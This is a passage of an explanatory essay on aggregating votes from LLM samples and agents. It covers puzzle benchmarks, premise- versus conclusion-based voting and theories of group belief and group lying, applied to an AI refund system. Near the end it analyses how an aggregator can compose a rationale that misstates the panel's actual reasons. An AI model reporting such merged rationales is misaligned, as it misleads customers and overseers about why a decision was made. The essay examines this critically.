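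Pushkin and Abbé's alternative, LEAD, first draws several predictions for the next step and accepts the step if they all agree. If they disagree, the model predicts eight steps at a time, starting from both the current position and the one before it. The system keeps only predictions that match the moves already made and votes on the next step until one option leads by three votes. On GPT-5.2's hardest step with 15 checkers of each colour, predictions were right 50% of the time when they started at that step, 74% when they started one step earlier, and 100% when they started two steps earlier.

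The table shows how often each method solved the whole puzzle, mostly over 50 attempts.

| Model | Checkers of each colour | Vote on each step | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 80% |
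| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 14 | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 15 | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 16 | 0% | 60% |

GPT-5.2's results with step voting swing between 0% and 100% because one or two hard steps can decide whether the whole attempt succeeds. Step voting helped when most samples got every step right, raising GPT-5.2's success rate from 36% to 100% with 14 checkers of each colour. LEAD did better on most of the harder puzzles but used several times as many tokens. With 12 checkers, o4-mini used 5.6 million tokens per attempt with LEAD, compared with 1.3 million with step voting.

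Unlike Meyerson and colleagues' system, the step voting in this comparison did not discard suspicious responses. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that discarding them would catch a model's confident errors, but they did not test this. They also found that different models fail on largely different steps, so a mixed panel might avoid some wrong majorities.

### Objections to premise-based voting

Both puzzles came with a fixed list of steps, but for most questions someone has to list the premises before members can vote on them. The choice of list can decide the result. Suppose a shop grants a refund if the item was either faulty or the wrong model, and the customer either returned it in time or had an extension. One member believes the item was faulty and came back in time. Another believes it was the wrong model and the customer had an extension. A third accepts none of these claims.

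A vote on the four separate facts rejects all of them by two to one, so there is no refund. A vote on the two "or" statements accepts both by two to one, so the customer gets a refund. Bovens and Rabinowicz call premise-based voting unstable for this reason. Conclusion-based voting gives the customer a refund whichever way someone divides the question.

One reply is to extract the premises from the members' reasoning afterwards, as Parulekar and colleagues do, although their method combines support for the premises with support for the answer. It used 4.1 times as many tokens as a vote on the answer, for almost the same accuracy. When a smaller model extracted the steps, accuracy fell slightly below that of the ordinary vote. The gain was clearer on tied votes, where the method was right 49.4% of the time, compared with 40.9% for picking a winner at random.

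One wrong premise can also decide the result, as in the hard steps of Checkers Jumping. Parulekar and colleagues describe another example from tax law, in which the question was whether Alice counts as a relative of Bob under a rule about the children of a taxpayer's brother or sister. Eight of 12 reasoning chains wrongly took Alice to be the taxpayer, so a vote on who the taxpayer was would have confirmed the mistake.

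Voting on premises protects against a mistake that only a few members make, whereas computing each model's decision separately, as in the screening experiment, does not. Shared mistakes are harder to fix, but they also weaken votes on the conclusion. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three models that judge how bets on real events turned out. Each was about 82% accurate, so a majority vote should have reached about 91% if their errors were independent, but combining the models added only about one percentage point.

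Yang and colleagues designed AgentAuditor to avoid this problem by evaluating the reasoning instead of counting votes, but the auditor is also a model and can make mistakes.

**Members may also reason in different ways**, and then they share few premises. Parulekar and colleagues' method did best on legal, medical and scientific questions, where correct chains of reasoning tended to state the same facts and rules. When only one of the two was right on these questions, it was their method 58 times and the ordinary vote 33 times. Their method did not improve on the ordinary vote for questions about stories, where correct chains reached the answer in different ways.

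A system can make its members comparable by prescribing one method for all of them, as in the puzzle studies. But it then loses the reassurance of different methods reaching the same answer, and a flaw in the method affects them all.

Bovens and Rabinowicz also raise the problem of strategic voting, in which a member who wants to block a conclusion votes against a premise it accepts. This matters less for samples that answer independently and have no stake in the result. But asking members to vote on each premise may keep them to the stated criteria, when they might otherwise base their answer on something else.

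### Sending close votes to a prover

A third option is to let the models vote but use a more reliable tool to settle the close cases. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) did this in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* for syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Five combinations of model and prompt voted on whether the conclusion of each of 960 syllogisms followed logically, even if it was absurd. When the vote was three to two, a language model translated the argument into formal logic, and Z3, a program that checks logical formulas, determined the answer.

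This happened 76 times. Z3 overruled the majority in 30 of those cases and was right in 19, which raised accuracy from 93.4% to 94.3%. The translator and prover alone scored only 74.7%, because the translator often misread valid arguments. In one, it apparently took "There are no humans that are not made of glass" to mean that no humans are made of glass, so Z3 correctly analysed a different argument from the one given. Letting Z3 also decide four-to-one votes lowered accuracy to 91.7%.

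A close vote on the answer is a poor signal of a split. In the original refund case, the five samples vote four to one to refuse, although they vote only three to two on each condition. In the pay-rise case, the employees are unanimous on the answer. FregeLogic would not send either case to the prover. A better trigger would be a conflict between the verdict and the majority premises, or a narrow vote on a premise that affects the answer.

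The prover would also have no reasoning errors to correct in a discursive dilemma, because every member reasons validly and the members disagree about the premises. Logic can't establish whether the customer used the item, so settling the refund case requires checking the return date and inspecting the item.

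## Whether the group believes the verdict it reports

Inspecting the item would show whether the refusal was correct, but not whether it was honest. In the refund case with three members, A thinks the item was returned on time and unused, B thinks it was on time but used, and C thinks it was unused but late. The system therefore tells the customer, by two votes to one, that no refund is due. Every member has answered sincerely. Yet most of them believe the item was on time, most believe it was unused, and all accept the rule that a customer who meets both conditions gets a refund. Someone could accuse the system of asserting something it does not believe.

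The accusation makes sense only if a group can have beliefs, and philosophers disagree about what that requires. They developed their accounts for committees, companies and governments. Applying those accounts to LLM ensembles and debates means assuming, for the sake of argument, that a language model's answer can count as a belief.

### Four accounts of group belief

On the simplest account, a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* associates this approach with the philosopher Anthony Quinton. In the refund case, the group then believes that no refund is due, so the refusal states what it believes. But the group also believes that the item came back in time and was unused, and both of these beliefs count against the refusal.

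This is harmless if we only want a summary of opinion, because we don't expect an opinion poll to be consistent. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) gives the example of Russia believing in 1916 that Rasputin was dishonest, which means roughly that a large majority of Russians believed it. But Porello (2017), in *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes*, argues that an agent cannot hold inconsistent beliefs at the same time, so a group whose beliefs are simply majority views cannot be an agent when those views conflict.

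The conflict would not arise if the group believed only what more than two thirds of its members believe. For the group to believe all three claims in the refund case, fewer than a third of its members could reject each one. At least one member would then have to believe all three, which no consistent member can. (With three premises, the threshold has to be three quarters.) But in a group of three, "more than two thirds" means everyone, so the group would believe the refund rule and nothing else about the case.

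Many philosophers hold that members' own beliefs are neither necessary nor sufficient for a group belief, as Lackey notes in *Group Belief*. One of them, Margaret Gilbert, says in *Joint Commitment* (2015) that people believe something together when they are jointly committed to believing it "as a body". Each person openly expresses readiness to enter the commitment, and all of them know that the others have done so. After that, nobody can normally withdraw alone, and they must act and talk as a single believer would. For example, if Betty and Joe are jointly committed to believing that Joe is a brilliant mathematician, Betty must not react with amazement when he tells her he is about to prove an important theorem.

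Independent samples never communicate, so they cannot enter such a commitment. On Gilbert's account, a self-consistency system therefore has no group beliefs about the premises or the verdict. Debating agents come closer because they read each other's answers, but they don't agree to be bound by an answer just by reading it.

An explicit agreement might be enough for the group to believe its verdict. Gilbert holds that one joint commitment can authorise some of the parties to create further joint commitments, as when Jane tells her husband Tom to decide where they go and he says "Okay!". If three agents made such an agreement to let the majority decide, the group would believe that no refund is due, and A would have to go along with that. The group would have no belief about the premises unless the agents had made a similar agreement about those.

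It is doubtful whether this is belief. *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* (2015) points to this worry about Gilbert's wording and proposes a revision. Jennifer Lackey objects that Gilbert's account gives groups too much control over what they believe. If a company's directors all knew that its product was dangerous but jointly accepted that it was safe, then on that account the company could advertise the product as safe without lying.

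List and Pettit hold that a group's attitudes are those its procedure produces and keeps coherent. Majority voting on every question cannot guarantee coherence, so the group needs another procedure. Under premise-based voting, the refund group would believe that a refund is due, although only A reached that conclusion. Porello points out that the group then draws an inference that most of its members do not.

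Conclusion-based voting produces only the attitude that no refund is due, so the group has no attitudes on the premises that could contradict it. But if the customer then asks whether the return was in time and whether the item was unused, votes among the same three members give "yes" both times. The system's three answers now conflict under its own rule, and the procedure has no step that would detect or repair this. On List and Pettit's view, it is hard to regard such a system as an agent with beliefs.

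On another version of the view, which Lackey attributes to Pettit, a group believes a conclusion, regardless of what it officially votes on, if majorities of the relevant members believe each of the premises they all know the conclusion depends on. The refund group would then believe that a refund is due even while its system reports that none is. Someone who accuses the system of lying has to rely on this version.

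Lackey's account, which Hormio (2022) quotes in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, has two conditions for group belief. A significant percentage of the group's operative members, those with authority over the matter, must hold the belief, and their combined grounds for it must not be "substantively incoherent".

*When do groups know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, uses an example about justified belief that shows why Lackey looks at grounds. Of 99 prison guards, 33 have good reason to believe that only Alan is planning an escape, 33 that only Bart is, and 33 that only Chris is. All 99 conclude that someone is planning one, so the verdict is unanimous under an "or" rule even though the guards disagree about who it is. But 66 guards believe that Alan is not planning an escape, and the same number believe this of Bart and of Chris, so the majority views together imply that nobody is.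 Lackey concludes that the group does not justifiably believe that an escape is planned, because the guards' grounds contradict one another.

In the refund case, the result depends on what counts as a ground. B refuses because the item was used, and C because it was late. If those are the only grounds, they are consistent, since an item can be both, and the group believes that no refund is due. It presumably also believes both premises, since Lackey's test compares the grounds for one belief, not one belief with another. But B also thinks the item came back in time, and C thinks it was unused. If we count those judgments as grounds too, the grounds contradict each other and the group does not believe its verdict.

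The broader reading has awkward results. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* gives the example of a tobacco company whose eleven directors all believe that smoking causes cancer. Six correctly remember which chemical is responsible, while five misremember the research and blame another, so each side denies what the other believes about the chemicals. If the board announces that smoking does not cause cancer, it is surely lying. Yet on Lackey's account the board would not believe that smoking causes cancer, because the directors' grounds conflict.

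Lackey also holds that a group does not really believe something if it would keep reaching different answers from the same evidence. Sampling can produce this instability. If a model produces A's, B's and C's readings equally often, three fresh samples will refuse the refund 74% of the time and grant it 26%. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* questions the requirement, because individuals also reach different beliefs depending on the circumstances, such as when they have to judge in a hurry.

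### The argument that a split verdict is a lie

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that you believe is false, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is untrue, so he has lied, even though the comrade happens to be there. Likewise, a refusal could be a lie even if the customer really had used the item.

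Hormio also quotes Lackey's definition for groups, which is similar. A group lies if and only if it states something it believes is false and intends to be deceptive about it. Being deceptive includes concealing information as well as trying to create a false belief.

The case against the refund system then runs as follows:

1. The group asserts, through the system, that no refund is due.
2. The group believes that the item came back in time and unused.
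3. The group accepts the rule that a customer who returns an item in time and unused is due a refund.
4. A group believes what its beliefs imply, so this group believes that a refund is due.
5. The group intends its statement to deceive the customer.
6. Therefore, the refusal is a group lie.

The rule is not in dispute, but every other premise is open to objection.

The shop asserts the verdict, but the beliefs belong to the samples. According to Marsili's *Group Assertions and Group Lies* (2023), a spokesperson asserts something for a group by explicitly presenting it as true and taking responsibility for it on the group's behalf, with the authority to do so. The shop has authorised the system to speak for it by using it to answer customers, whereas the samples have not authorised anyone. To attribute the samples' beliefs to the shop, we would have to treat the samples as its operative members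 on refunds, meaning that their views count as the shop's, much as a board's views might count as its company's.

If majority support is enough for group belief, the group believes the premises, but it also believes that no refund is due. The argument works only if majority support makes a premise the group's belief but does not do the same for the conclusion, as in the version of the premise-based account that Lackey attributes to Pettit.

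Lackey argues against the premise-based account with a case in which the majority views on the premises conflict with the members' conclusion. Three directors of a tobacco company agree that smoking is safe if and only if it does not cause lung cancer, emphysema or heart disease. Each believes that it causes exactly one of these, a different one for each director. All three therefore think smoking is unsafe, but a majority rejects each individual danger. On the premise-based account, the board believes that smoking is safe and can say so honestly. Lackey thinks the board would be lying. Anyone who holds that the refund system lies by following its members' conclusions, and that the tobacco board lies by contradicting them, would have to explain what separates the two cases.

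*Believing is said of groups in many ways* changes the tobacco example to test whether a group believes what its beliefs imply. The three people are now scientists advising the public, and they have misleading evidence that smoking is safe. Because the stakes are high, they count themselves as believing something only if they are more than 95% sure of it. For each of two diseases, each scientist is 99% sure that smoking does not cause it. Each is only 93% sure about the remaining disease, which is a different one for each scientist. None of them can therefore be more than 93% sure that smoking causes none of the three, so none believes that smoking is safe.

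Averaging the scientists' confidence makes the committee 97% sure about each disease, which is enough for belief. But if it treats the three risks as independent, it should be only about 91% sure that smoking is safe (0.97³). It would then believe all three premises without believing the conclusion they imply. If the risks are closely related, its confidence in the conclusion could exceed 95%, and it could honestly announce that smoking is safe. Averaging the scientists' confidence in the conclusion itself could not produce that figure, because none of them is more than 93% sure of it.

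Another objection, raised by a commenter on the forum post *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus*, is that there is no such thing as "the" majority, because each vote has a different one. Porello makes this precise with a logic that has two kinds of "and". One allows different groups to support the two claims, while the other requires a single group to support both. In the refund case, a majority supports each condition, but only A supports both. If the refund rule uses the stricter "and", the majority views do not imply a refund.

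This removes the contradiction, but under the shop's rule, a customer who returned the item in time and unused is due a refund however the members voted. A group that stands by both premises therefore still has to explain why it reported a verdict against the refund.

The group could resolve the conflict by granting the refund or by reconsidering whether the item was unused. To be consistent, it must give something up, but logic doesn't determine what, so the conflict doesn't establish that the group already believes a refund is due.

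A plain self-consistency system apparently involves no intent to deceive. The members give the answers they reach, and the program only counts them. An aggregator is usually told to produce a good response, not a misleading one.

Marsili argues that lying does not require an intention to deceive. Suppose everyone has seen proof that Volkswagen's board knew about the company's emissions cheating, but a legal loophole protects the directors as long as the company denies that they knew. If Volkswagen issues the denial without expecting to fool anyone, Marsili still counts it as a lie.

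Without the intention requirement, the accusation depends on whether the group is insincere. Marsili counts a group as insincere if it is closer to believing that its statement is false than true. By this test, a government is insincere if it considers a threat unlikely but announces it as fact. All the officials in that example agree, and Marsili leaves open how to apply the test when members disagree. If each member counts equally, the refund group is closer to believing its refusal than disbelieving it, by two to one.

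Hormio describes another possibility, "narrative confusion", in which a group's members pull it in different directions and it makes untrue statements without meaning to deceive. A new political party might do this before settling its aims. A split verdict seems closer to narrative confusion than to a lie, although the members of a voting system can share every aim and rule and still vote differently.

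### Three ways to report the refusal

The verdict may be honest while the explanation is not. The shop could send the customer any of these messages:

| Output | What the customer reads |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict | No refund is due. |
| Verdict with one member's rationale | No refund is due. One reviewer found that the item was used. |
| Verdict with a composed rationale | No refund is due. We found that the item was late and used. |

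The bare verdict makes no claim about reasons, which becomes a problem when the customer asks for one. According to Marsili, anyone who asserts something becomes responsible for defending it if challenged. But the shop cannot name a ground for refusal that most members accept. Kornhauser and Sager observe that a person can at least hope that her reasons, fully considered, support her decision, whereas a group's reasons and decision may have no such connection.

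The second message is accurate as long as it attributes the reason to one reviewer, though it leaves out that the other two disagree. If the shop drops "One reviewer found" and writes "because the item was used", the message becomes a claim about why the system refused. That claim is at best incomplete, since B's vote would have lost without C's.

The third message is worse because it attributes to the group the merged explanation that an aggregator can make up. No member holds this explanation, so it fails both the simple account and Lackey's requirement of significant support, and the agents have not jointly committed themselves to it. The procedural account could still count it as the group's if the shop treats the aggregator's writing as the step that forms the group's official reasons. Even then, these reasons did not produce the vote, because the aggregator wrote them afterwards.

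This can happen even when everyone is sincere. The aggregator only collects reasons that B and C gave, but the words "we found" wrongly present a list of different members' reasons as a finding by the group.

More careful wording can still mislead. "Reviewers who refused cited lateness and use" is true, but a customer would probably take it to mean the reviewers agreed on both. Marsili distinguishes misleading from lying with the example of a company that advertises the smoke from its e-cigarettes as safe while knowing that the battery can explode. The advertisement is true, but it leaves customers with a false belief about the product.

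The difference matters to a customer who wants to appeal. She should have to disprove only one of the two claims, but after reading that the item was late and used, she would reasonably think she had to disprove both. If a postal receipt convinces C that the return was in time, C will vote with A and the refund will win two to one. She could see this if the message gave the votes on each condition as well as on the refund, although that would also encourage her to appeal.

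### A designer who hides splits

Even if the system has no intention to deceive, the people who run it can have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can lie to others through something that is not a person, for example by entering false answers at a bank's cash machine. A designer could likewise lie to customers through a refund system.

Suppose the designer has the system record every split, hides the record from customers, and still has the system write "We found that the item was late and used". The designer knows the group made no such finding and wants customers to believe it did, which meets the traditional definition of a lie. The lie is about the group's reasons but not necessarily about the refund, since the designer may sincerely think refusing it was correct.

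When the group reports only a verdict, hiding the record is harder to call a lie. The traditional definition of lying requires a statement, so silence about the split is not a lie. The silence could still be deceptive, particularly if the shop has told customers that it will disclose disagreements. Lackey's definition covers attempts to conceal information, but it also requires the group to believe that what it states is false.

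Philosophers call a statement "bullshit" when the speaker makes it without regard for whether it is true. In an example Marsili adapts from Lackey, BP's managers declare the chemicals used to clean up an oil spill safe without trying to find out whether they are. A company does much the same if it promises customers "the panel's shared reasons" without ever comparing the members' reasons.

One part of a company can also have the relevant knowledge while another part speaks to the public. In 2019, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency said that climate change was not the top environmental crisis, although the agency's scientists had reported otherwise for years. Hormio counts this as a lie by the agency even if its head believed it, because an authorised spokesperson set aside what the agency knew. By the same reasoning, a company may be lying if its engineers have documented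 splits and its spokesperson announces that every explanation reflects the majority's reasons, even if the spokesperson is sincere.

The right remedy depends on where the fault lies. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* suggests that a fine may suit a company whose board believed the opposite of what it said, because shareholders will put pressure on the board. If the company believed the opposite only in the sense that its rules for forming views led to that result, requiring it to change those rules makes more sense. A shop that did not know its system could split had no such belief at board level, so the more useful remedy is probably to change how the members vote or how the system words its explanations.
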